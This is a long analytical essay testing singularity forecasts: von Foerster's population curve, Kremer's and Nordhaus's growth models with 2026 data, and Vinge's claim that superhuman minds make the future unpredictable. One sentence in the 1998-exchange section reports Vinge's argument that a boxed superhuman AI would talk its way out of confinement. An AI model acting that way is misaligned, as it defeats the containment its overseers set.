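The formula predicted population well for thirty years. It beat many demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), and if anything its predictions were too low. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) says population fell below the curve from about 1993, while *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Willms, puts it still above the curve in 1994. Population and the curve were so close by then that the crossing year probably depends on which population estimate is used.

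The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the population did. Kremer's figures have the world's population growing by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. The formula gives 1.6%, 1.9% and 2.4%. Growth was therefore too slow in the 1980s, but the population began that decade 12% above the predicted level and stayed above it until the mid-1990s. Someone who checked only the population size would have noticed the failure more than ten years late.

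Parents were having fewer children, which Pielke attributes to rising incomes, schooling and the move to cities. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. The birth rate has since fallen to slightly less than half its 1960 level without any such worldwide mechanism.

Moving the date to 2032, the end of the forecast's margin of error, doesn't fix the forecast, because with nothing else changed the formula would still give about 33 billion people now. A better defence is that the forecast was conditional. The population would approach infinity *if* it went on growing as it had for two thousand years. That is still true, but only as a matter of algebra. The testable claim was that the population would keep to the curve, and it didn't.

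The formula had to fail at some point because there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. At the start of 2026, it gives a population growth rate of 114% a year, which would take more than two births a year for every female on Earth, including newborn girls. Sandberg describes a later version by Kapitza that accounts for this limit. In that version, the population never becomes infinite, and it grows fastest around the year 2000.

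### How good the historical evidence is

Kremer went much further back, to a million years ago, and compared the world's population at 37 dates with how fast it grew afterwards. The growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Population size and growth rate should be unrelated if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population. Extrapolating the observed relationship from the 1960 population of 3.02 billion gives an infinite population in 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

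Random errors in the ancient population figures are less damaging than they seem, because they make Kremer's pattern harder to find. If someone underestimates the population at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly. Kremer admits that the problem would be more serious if the compilers had filled gaps in the figures with a theory of growth in mind, though he thinks his main source held a different theory from his own.

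A harder problem is that the pattern is much weaker before modern times. Kremer reports population growth of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600. The average population in his table is roughly 20 million for the earlier period and 270 million for the later one. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it would have been about thirteen times as high in the later period, but it only doubled. Much of the excellent overall fit comes from the last few centuries.

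Kremer also has evidence independent of this long series. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated several inhabited regions that had shared much the same technology. The larger regions could hold more people, so on Kremer's theory they should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
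| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

By 1500 the order of technological advance matched the order of size. A random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. The chance falls to 1 in 120 if we include Flinders Island, near Tasmania, whose last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

This is suggestive, but larger regions also tend to differ in other ways, such as having more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the 1 in 24 may overstate the evidence that size matters. The quantities do not fit well either. Kremer's equation produces the Old World's density in 1500 only if population raises growth more than six times as strongly as it does in his world data. Even then, the equation gives the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, less than a sixth of the estimate in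 the table.

Tasmania also suggests a different mechanism. Its people once made bone tools and later stopped. Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes a 2004 model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which a population of about 4,000 was too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. This supports the link between population and technology, but it concerns how many people it takes to preserve an invention, so it doesn't show that eight billion people will invent twice as fast as four billion.

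Estimates of total output are only a weak check on the population evidence, because for much of history they were derived partly from population growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy as well as its population. But its economic series comes from DeLong, who used the same ancient population estimates as Kremer. Hanson (2000) explains that DeLong found that output per person and population growth rose together between about 1850 and 1950, then used that relation to estimate output in earlier periods without figures. Faster population growth in those periods therefore automatically raises the estimate of output.

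Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines whether the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size between the beginning of farming and the twentieth century. A commenter replied that a singularity requires only p above 1, not strict proportionality (p = 2), and estimated p at about 1.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. The commenter is right about the mathematics, but the estimate depends on ancient output figures and assumes that one smooth process has been at work all along.

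Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, divided history into hunting, farming and industrial eras, each with its own steady exponential growth, and found doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. This model fitted the data better than a hyperbolic curve did. On Hanson's account, growth has sped up in jumps. Another jump may come, but the earlier ones don't imply a date at which growth becomes infinite.

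### What broke in the 1960s

Scott Alexander (2019) wrote in "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, that even an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth around the early 21st century. The trend broke because population growth stopped accelerating.

Kremer explains why the break was likely. A population can grow only so fast, but in his model technology improves faster as the population rises. Eventually population growth can't keep up with technology, and output per person begins to rise above subsistence. At first, higher income means more surviving children, but beyond a certain income parents have fewer, perhaps because their time is worth more or because they want to educate each child for longer. At 0.52 percentage points per billion people, population growth should have exceeded 2% a year once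 the population passed 3.8 billion, in the early 1970s. Actual growth had peaked at about 2% in the decade before. The explanation is good, but Kremer published it more than twenty years after the peak, so it was not a forecast.

Kremer's second premise, that people turn any surplus into more children, is therefore false in rich societies, so the squared term drops out of his equation.

His third premise is in trouble too. If technology improves in proportion to population, it should now be improving almost three times as fast as in 1960. Kremer discusses an objection from the economist Charles Jones, that productivity growth was flat or falling in the decades after the war even though the population was rising. He therefore considers a weaker equation, in which existing technology helps inventors less than he first assumed. With some rough figures for recent growth, it becomes

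A' = BL^1.2 A^0.4

As long as surpluses still lead to population growth, this equation gives much the same accelerating population as before. But if L stops growing, A^0.4 is the only factor that still changes. This is the general equation with p = 0.4, so technology grows more slowly than an exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, has tried to defend the accelerating loop. In Sandberg's summary, he argues that parents have switched from having many children to having a few in whom they invest more, and that these children contribute more in return. This could explain why slower population growth need not slow invention. But the defense works only if technology has kept accelerating since 1970. The American productivity figures in More's reader do not support this, since percentage growth was slower after 1985 than before.

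### Machines in place of births

Alexander thinks artificial intelligence could repair the chain, because it might turn money directly into researchers, without the twenty-year wait for them to grow up. Rising incomes led parents to have fewer children, but they would not lead companies to add fewer machines, because a company will keep adding them as long as each one earns more than it costs.

In Hanson's model of the wider economy, as Sandberg describes it, computers at first make human workers more valuable because the two do different work. As machines that can do human work become cheaper, they replace people, and wages fall along with the price of computers. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as now and doubles within months. Whether people become richer depends on how much of the capital they still own. Hanson does not assume that faster economic growth speeds up technology.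 His machine economy grows exponentially and very fast, like a Leontief economy with better equipment.

For growth to accelerate towards a date, machines also have to speed up invention. Suppose that machines do the research in Kremer's weaker equation, that their number rises in proportion to technology, and that they are as useful as the people they replace. L^1.2 then becomes A^1.2, and the exponents on A add up to 1.6. Because this is greater than 1, the finite-time singularity returns, and each doubling of technology takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

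That result depends heavily on the 1.2. A thousand copies of one researcher may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If doubling the number of machine researchers raised the rate of invention by only 40%, the exponent would be about 0.5 and the total would be 0.9, but it must exceed 1. Sandberg reports the same condition for a model in which research uses capital. With a fixed human population, growth can become infinite only if the exponents on capital and existing technology add up to more than 1.

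The repaired chain therefore has two measurable numbers. The first is the share of the work of building machines and doing research that machines can do. If that share stuck at 99%, a fixed human workforce would eventually limit growth again, though at a far higher level. The second is the sum of the exponents, and evidence about it would have to come from feedback in AI research itself. If laboratories multiplied their machine researchers tenfold and inventions arrived hardly any faster, that would be strong evidence against the chain.

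The most direct test is whether world output takes less and less time to double while the human population barely grows. At 3% growth a year, a doubling takes 23 years, so waiting for two would take 46. The economist William Nordhaus has looked for signs that should appear sooner.

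## Nordhaus's economic singularity and its tests

Nordhaus, whose best-known work is on the economics of climate change, borrowed the idea of a singularity from computer scientists and gave it the economic analysis that he thought they had left out. He circulated a draft in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes a boundary in the progress of information technology and artificial intelligence, after which improvements spread through the economy at an increasing pace and growth rises rapidly. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), keeps this definition. (Chace (2025) uses "economic singularity" for something else, the moment when there are no longer any jobs for the vast majority of people.)

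In the purest form of the model, growth rises without limit, which no statistical office could record. In the 2017 version, Nordhaus therefore defines the singularity as the point when the economy grows by more than 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in less than four years. He does not say how long growth must stay above 20%. It should be several years, since a single year of such growth might only be a recovery from a war or a pandemic.

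### Why cheap computing is not enough

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus points out that such a fall doesn't necessarily affect the economy as a whole, though enthusiasts often treat it as evidence of a coming singularity. People need food as well as software, and producing almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as computation. The effect on growth depends on how readily consumers and firms switch to whatever is getting cheaper.

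Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 1.25% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 1.25, and firms spend slightly more on machines relative to wages. If they use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and their relative spending on machines falls. At an elasticity of exactly 1, relative spending stays the same.

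The elasticity of substitution also applies to consumers' choices between goods. Nordhaus imagines an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. For example, productivity might grow by 20% a year in information and 1% in handicrafts. If the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts towards information and overall growth approaches 20%. If it is below 1, people consume more and more information but spend a shrinking share of their income on it. Nearly all spending eventually goes to handicrafts, and overall growth falls towards 1%. The economist William Baumol described this drag on growth, now known as Baumol's cost disease.

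A shift in spending can therefore raise growth, but only to the rate of the fastest industry. It can't produce growth that keeps accelerating.

American consumers have not shifted their spending toward the goods whose prices fall fastest, as the singularity would require. In the 2017 version, Nordhaus compares prices with spending in 89 categories of consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He concedes that one rapidly improving category would be enough for a singularity if it took over the whole budget, and an average of 89 could hide it. The most likely candidates are six groups of information goods and services, such as telephones and internet access. Their combined price fell steadily and their combined share rose in every period he examined. But the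 six did not show a consistent pattern of elastic demand, and people may have spent more on them because they were richer or the products were new, rather than because prices fell.

### One economy, two elasticities

On the supply side, the model has two inputs, labour and "information capital". The usual formula for output when the elasticity of substitution is a constant σ, and both inputs start out equally important, is

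Y = [½M^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here L is the amount of labour and M is effective machines (their number multiplied by their quality). With one unit of labour, the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(½/M + ½) when σ is 0.5, and to Y = (½√M + ½)² when σ is 2. In the table, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, and capital's share is the fraction of total income that goes to machine owners.

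| Effective machines | Output, σ = 0.5 | Capital's share, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 2 | Capital's share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 2.25 | 67% |
| 16 | 1.88 | 6% | 6.25 | 80% |
| 64 | 1.97 | 1.5% | 20.25 | 89% |
| 256 | 1.99 | 0.4% | 72.25 | 94% |

When σ is 0.5, output never reaches 2, however many machines there are, because there is too little labour to go with them. If effective machines quadruple every 20 years (7.2% a year), output growth falls from 2.4% a year at first to less than 0.1% in the last 20 years of the table. When σ is 2, output growth rises from 4.1% to 6.6% a year over the same period.

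It would level off at 7.2% if the supply of machines kept to that schedule. Growth goes further in Nordhaus's model because the economy reinvests part of its output in more machines. As capital's share approaches 100%, output becomes proportional to effective machines, so

Y = cAK

where K is the number of machines, A is their quality and c is a constant. If the economy saves a share s of its output, the number of machines grows at the rate scA. When quality improves by 10% a year, that rate itself rises by 10% a year and doubles about every seven years. Suppose the number of machines is growing by 5% a year. Adding the 10% improvement in quality, output grows by about 15%. After seven years or so it grows by 20%, then by 30%, 50% and 90% at further intervals of about seven years.

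*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, notes that, oddly, growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Kremer's population model needed ever faster invention, whereas here a steady 10% rate is enough, provided machines can easily replace people. Output also stays finite at every date, so the model has no finite-time singularity of the kind that made the 1960 population forecast fail.

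Nordhaus's own simulation, in the 2017 version, assumes a constant labour force, quality improvement of 10% a year and a σ of 1.25. Growth exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%.

Wages rise in this world too, and by year 80 of the simulation they are growing by 200% a year, although workers' share of total income is shrinking towards zero. In the table, when σ is 2, labour's share falls from 50% to 6%, but the pay of the one unit of labour rises from 0.5 to 4.25. Wages rise only for people whom machines replace imperfectly. If machines can fully replace someone, that person's pay falls with the price of machines, as in Hanson's model. Nordhaus gives the example of the nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", who could add several columns of figures at once and commanded high pay until mechanical calculators arrived.

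### Six tests on American data

If the economy is on this path, several measurable quantities should already be changing. The table lists the six supply-side tests and their results in the 2017 version. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't account for.

| Prediction | American data | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Earlier studies and recent figures | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
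| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity by decade, 1890–2014 | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | All income except pay, 1948–2015 | Up about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990, nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Private capital adjusted for quality, since 1960 | The ratio fell slowly and then levelled off | Negative |
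| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Private assets, 1960–2012 | Its share rose, mostly through intellectual property | Positive |
| Industries outside information technology show gains that the statistics missed in computing | Their productivity, up to 2014 | No broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". He projected forward the trends in the two tests with positive results. If capital's share kept rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. (In his summary he puts this 100 years away, which would be closer to 2117 but still within that margin.) Information capital would not dominate the capital stock within a century.

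The verdict softened slightly between versions. Overcoming Bias reported that in the 2015 draft, the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1 and four of the six predictions had the wrong sign. By 2017 the elasticity result was ambiguous. In the opening of the journal version, as reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), a post on an investment blog, Nordhaus calls the conclusion "tentative" and says the tests can give early warning.

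The ambiguous result matters more than one result in six normally would. In this model, an elasticity of 0.9 rules out the singularity and 1.25 makes it inevitable as long as machines keep improving faster than the workforce grows, so an estimate of "about 1" leaves both outcomes possible. The 2017 version also has some evidence that the elasticity of substitution is above 1 for information capital in particular, although the figure for equipment may have been lower since 2000.

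The projected dates are weaker evidence than the tests, because capital's share does not follow a straight line in the model. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income rises in proportion to effective capital per worker raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. To go from 40% of income, roughly its level in 2015, to 80%, that ratio must increase sixfold. If σ is 1.25, the power is one fifth, so effective capital per worker must grow by a factor of 6⁵, or 7,776. The wait depends on how quickly it accumulates:

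| Elasticity | Effective capital per worker grows 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 207 years | 108 years | 49 years |
| 1.25 | 94 years | 49 years | 22 years |
| 2 | 38 years | 20 years | 9 years |

At an elasticity of 1.25 and growth of 10%, the result is close to Nordhaus's estimate of a century. But the model predicts that this growth will speed up, and extending the present trend leaves out that acceleration. The date of 2100 is therefore best read as what to expect if growth stays at its present rate.

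Capital's share is also an imperfect measure of what the model describes. The model's only capital is information capital, but the test counts all income other than pay, including rent, mineral royalties and the earnings of the self-employed, so rising rents would help the economy pass. Nordhaus notes that some analysts attribute much of the increase in capital's share to housing or measurement error, so it could have little to do with computers.

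### The readings in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows three of the six tests, along with its own indicators, and updates the results every month. It uses official American statistics, such as the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures for capital. The results of 1 July 2026 contain "no decisive evidence of transformation". The researchers use "transformation" to mean an economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

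| Evidence for explosive growth | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; real interest rates; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share of what buyers pay for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
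| Contradictory | None |

Capital's share and information capital still pass their tests, as they did in 2017, and productivity growth still fails. The clearest change is in computing equipment. In the 2017 version, computing equipment's share of private assets had recently been falling. Its share of business equipment, a slightly different measure, has since recovered to the level of the early 2000s. This moves in the predicted direction, but the earlier peak did not lead to a singularity.

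The researchers fit a trend to each series up to 2019, then simulate how far it might have drifted by now if it had stayed around its 2010 level. They count a reading above 95% of the simulations as strong evidence. A series can therefore get the top rating without speeding up, if it was rising before 2010 and continued at the same pace. The researchers chose this method deliberately, because they regard a persistent trend as evidence. In their notes on both strong indicators, they say only that each continues its historical upward trend. Anyone looking for an effect of recent AI would want a break in that trend.

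Two of the neutral indicators come closest to measuring the self-copying machines of the economic chain. Researchers trace how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital and how much goes to workers, along the whole supply chain. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making both the product and the machines that make it, with no paid labour at any stage. Capital's share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

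The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped the other three tests. Up-to-date estimates of the elasticity are hard to produce, and official statistics can't be used to track the gains they miss, though the researchers plan to add a measure of those gains. They dropped the ratio of capital to output because they are not sure which way it should move. It might rise early in a boom as firms accumulate machines, but it should eventually fall as each unit of capital produces more and more.

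The two-elasticity table supports their doubt. When σ is 0.5 and the economy stagnates, effective machines per unit of output rise from 1 to about 128. When σ is 2, they rise only from 1 to about 3.5 and can never exceed 4. A large rise in this ratio is therefore more typical of stagnation, so Nordhaus's negative result on this test is weak evidence against a singularity.

Sources also disagree about interest rates. The 2017 version says that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, while the Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats rising rates as a sign of acceleration. The lab's view fits the equations better, because if capital receives nearly all of output and each machine produces more every year, the return on owning a machine must rise.

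Overall growth is the simplest measure. According to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the American think tank FAI, the growth of the American economy stayed on trend from 2002 to 2024. It exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The post also uses a simple statistical model to estimate what would count as a break from the trend. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside the normal range, but one at 5% would not. The model is fitted to only about twenty quarters, so the range is rough. It can still be used to check Elon Musk's forecast, quoted in the post, of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which means by the middle of 2027 at the latest.

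### What the statistics may miss

Defenders of the singularity sometimes argue that the growth has already happened and statisticians have failed to record it. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that official figures did not capture Silicon Valley's output. Nordhaus agrees that the figures understate output in some industries, such as mobile phones. But many information products are tools for other businesses. If those tools had been improving much faster than the figures showed, the banks and factories that used them would have had unexplained gains in productivity, and they didn't.

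This answer does not cover free services that go straight to consumers. FAI reports Ray Kurzweil's estimate that social media were worth over $1 trillion a year to American users in about 2019, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue. He put a price on the time people spend there, which is a generous method because an hour on social media may be worth less than an hour's pay. His estimate equals about 5% of American output at the time. Even if it is right, spreading it over the roughly fifteen years in which social media grew up adds only about a third of a percentage point a year to growth.

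A more recent gap concerns the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page summarises *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, an August 2026 report by Isabel Juniewicz and three colleagues. They estimate that official figures have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. This income is missed because other companies make Nvidia's chips. The gap could widen to 2 points by 2028. A 2-point correction would be large, but it would leave growth far below 20%. It would also not pass the 2017 test for hidden gains, which concerns gains outside information technology.

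### Bottlenecks and late warnings

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised a more basic difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Output depends on many tasks, and doing one very well does not make up for failing at another, so growth may depend on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. In their model, automation can continue indefinitely while growth and capital's share of income stay steady, because the automated tasks become so cheap that they make up a shrinking share of spending.

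Suppose fitting a kitchen takes ten tasks, each costing $100 in wages, so the kitchen costs $1,000. Machines then take over nine of the tasks for $1 each, and the price falls to $109. Even if the machines became free, the price would fall only to $100, because a person would still do the tenth task, such as helping the owner choose a worktop.

Machines may replace people completely within a task even though tasks cannot replace one another. The elasticity for the whole economy combines both kinds of substitution, so an estimate near 1 does not imply that machines are mediocre substitutes for people. They could be perfect substitutes in most tasks and useless in the rest. Nordhaus accepts that a singularity would require AI to cover all human activities, including laying hands on patients, reading bedtime stories and choosing presidential candidates, but he expects at least one occupation,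 protecting humans from the machines, to survive.

Bottlenecks are a reason to expect slower growth, but they also weaken the claim that the tests would give early warning. When machines do nine of the kitchen's ten tasks, they account for $9 of the $109 cost, so capital's share is only 8%. Costs have almost stopped falling. Someone applying the tests to this business would conclude that no dramatic change was near. If a machine then becomes able to do the tenth task for $1, the price drops from $109 to $10 and capital's share jumps to 100%. The 2017 version acknowledges that the elasticity may change over time, but its simulation keeps the elasticity constant, and the decades of visible warning depend on that assumption.

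A whole economy is unlikely to change as suddenly as one kitchen business, because the last tasks left to people differ between industries and machines would probably master them at different times. Some industries should then lose nearly all their paid labour well before the rest, so the change may be visible in Stanford's industry-by-industry figures before it is visible in the national average. Businesses also take years to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with steam and electricity, so a capable machine could exist for some time before it raised growth or showed up in the statistics.

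New kinds of work could keep bottlenecks in place. Nordhaus discusses work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who describe a race in which automation takes over people's tasks while innovation creates more complex ones that people do better. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines would do the automating themselves, and would automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. He admits that this is highly speculative. His reply also assumes that machines become superintelligent, while his growth equations require only that they be cheap, improving and easy to substitute for labour.

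He gives a simpler example with pilots. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none means that the number of flights no longer depends on the number of pilots. Earlier inventions such as steam, electricity and computers mostly reduced the labour a task needed rather than eliminating it, so the long record of steady growth under them is limited evidence about what eliminating it would do. Flights without pilots would still be limited by the supply of mechanics, fuel and runways.

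Nordhaus is optimistic about material limits. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 150 kilowatts. A desktop machine of the 2010s used 75 watts and needed about one ten-trillionth of the energy per calculation. He infers that miniaturisation could in principle reduce the resources needed per unit of output as fast as output grows. Computing is an especially favourable example, though, because a calculation has no fixed physical size, while a loaf of bread needs a certain amount of flour.

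## Vinge's definition: a future that cannot be predicted

Vernor Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which people can no longer predict what comes next. Nordhaus's tests, by contrast, assume that an economist can say in advance how a singularity would show up in the national accounts. In a 2001 interview reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that once machines reached human intelligence, "the creative impetus would not be from us", so what followed would be in some sense unknowable.

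His January 1983 piece in *Omni* compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. Much of it concerned a problem for novelists. Vinge thought that nobody could realistically extrapolate to an interstellar future any more, and that an author who set a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for readers to follow the story.

A decade later, Vinge (1993) generalized the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that technology would soon create minds greater than ours, through computers, computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He called this a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". Without superhuman minds, he expected only a glut of new technology that society would never properly absorb.

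Vinge was less consistent about how much foresight people would lose. He told the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in a remark reproduced by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1998 he claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In notes for a later talk, Vinge (2005), he wrote "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" and added that nothing need become infinite. Most of the dispute over his definition concerns the difference between "completely unknowable" and "less understandable".

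### The forecast and where it stands

Vinge's forecast of when such minds will arrive is separate from his claim about predictability, and either could be right without the other. Such minds might arrive in 2029, for example, and turn out to be fairly predictable.

Vinge's 1993 paper has three versions of the forecast. In the abstract, he predicted that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. In the body, he predicted that it would actually be created within that time. He then noted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

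The thirty years ended in March 2023 without a superhuman mind, so the second version failed. The first is hard to judge because, if "means" covers only hardware, someone who builds such a mind in 2035 could claim that the computers of 2023 would have been enough. The deadline for the third is still about four years away. AI systems now produce mathematics faster than mathematicians can check it, but Vinge compared the change he expected to the rise of humans among the animals, and no system yet surpasses people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees.

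Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong, which few other forecasters of a singularity have done. He predicted that if machine minds could not be built, hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work. Processor clock speeds did level off, but computing as a whole kept getting cheaper.

In 1998 Vinge suggested another possible barrier, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) The effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware improved a thousandfold every twenty years, software would then gain only a fixed amount in each of those periods, so exponential progress in hardware would produce linear progress in what machines could do. Vinge left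 open whether this was true and proposed watching how engineers built their largest systems. He would bet on the barrier if they kept to deterministic software engineering, but thought a singularity more likely if they turned to non-deterministic methods closer to biology.

They did turn to such methods. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. This supports Vinge more than the timing of his predictions does, but it is a sign he named in advance, not the singularity itself.

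### Why a greater mind might be unpredictable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who agreed with Vinge, thought his statements too abstract to debate. In a post that Hanson quoted in September 1998, he asked for a specific model with "challengeable assumptions". The claim about prediction can take this form:

1. To predict what a mind will do, one must match it.
2. Minds that no human can match will shape the future.
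3. So no human can predict that future.

The argument is valid if "shape" means that everything worth predicting depends on what those minds do. Chess is a good test of the first premise. An amateur who could always predict a grandmaster's next move could play that move herself and be as strong as the grandmaster. She is weaker, so she can't always predict the moves. Even if she guesses each one correctly half the time, her chance of getting forty in a row is about one in a trillion.

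She can still predict the result. Chess federations give players ratings, and a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should score on average

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

The formula doesn't involve moves, and anyone with a calculator can use it. Its forecast also becomes more certain as the gap in ability widens, though the premise implies almost the opposite. The premise is true of the details of what a stronger mind does, but not of the outcome.

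The amateur can foresee the outcome because she knows the rules and what her opponent wants. If the grandmaster is playing a child and means to lose, the formula assigns a high probability to the wrong result. If two grandmasters of equal strength play each other, the amateur can say only that either may win, though she still knows that no rook will move diagonally. The argument would therefore be more defensible with a weaker first premise, that predicting the outcome of a greater mind's actions requires knowing its goals, its limits and whether it has rivals. The conclusion would then depend on how much people know about the minds they build, and they could learn more.

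"Match" is ambiguous as well. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. A human mind sped up a million times would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. A person could follow every step, but centuries too late to make a forecast. Strong superhumanity is the harder case, because extra time may not be enough to understand it. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

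### Hanson's exchange of 1998

The best criticism of Vinge's idea came from an exchange he took part in. Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for three separate claims: that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that the future becomes unpredictable. If the first two came true and the third did not, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed. Bostrom thought this was purely a question about words, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

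He had a more serious objection to unpredictability. It is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, not only that nobody does. There would then be no point in trying to make the singularity go well, since nobody could tell what any action would lead to. This is damaging to the 1993 paper, in which Vinge asks how people might guide events to survive. Vinge also predicts there how a superhuman mind would behave, arguing that one locked away from the world would talk its way out.

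Bostrom thought some forecasts were possible. He argued that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If it kept the values its makers gave it, one could work out roughly what it would do with the matter it reached. Like the chess forecast, this one relies on a known goal and overwhelming ability. The forecast is only as reliable as our knowledge of the goal, and Bostrom accepted that the makers might give the superintelligence the wrong values by mistake.

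Vinge made some concessions. He described very fast progress as "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, which removes it from the definition. He reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and the progress that follows will be less understandable than past progress.

Robin Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish, which assumes that minds stand in a single line and that each is incomprehensible to those far below it. Goldfish fail to understand us, he argued, because they have no capacity for abstract thought. People have general language and a developed science of mind, so they should be able to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own, even if they need new concepts to do it. Hanson thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, with no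 point beyond which prediction becomes impossible. He also thought the word "unknowable" had done harm by stopping many clever people from thinking past a certain date, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had come to find a milder picture more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person but draws on extraordinarily good intuition, much as people rely on unconscious mental processes. He said that speculating about superhumans was fun and, if the transition was slow, "a matter of life and death".

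In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney takes up the comparison with insects and points out that insects do predict people in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly flies away from large animals, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around people. Their behaviour embodies a crude model of the world that works at its own level of detail. People might likewise draw some simple and correct conclusions about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

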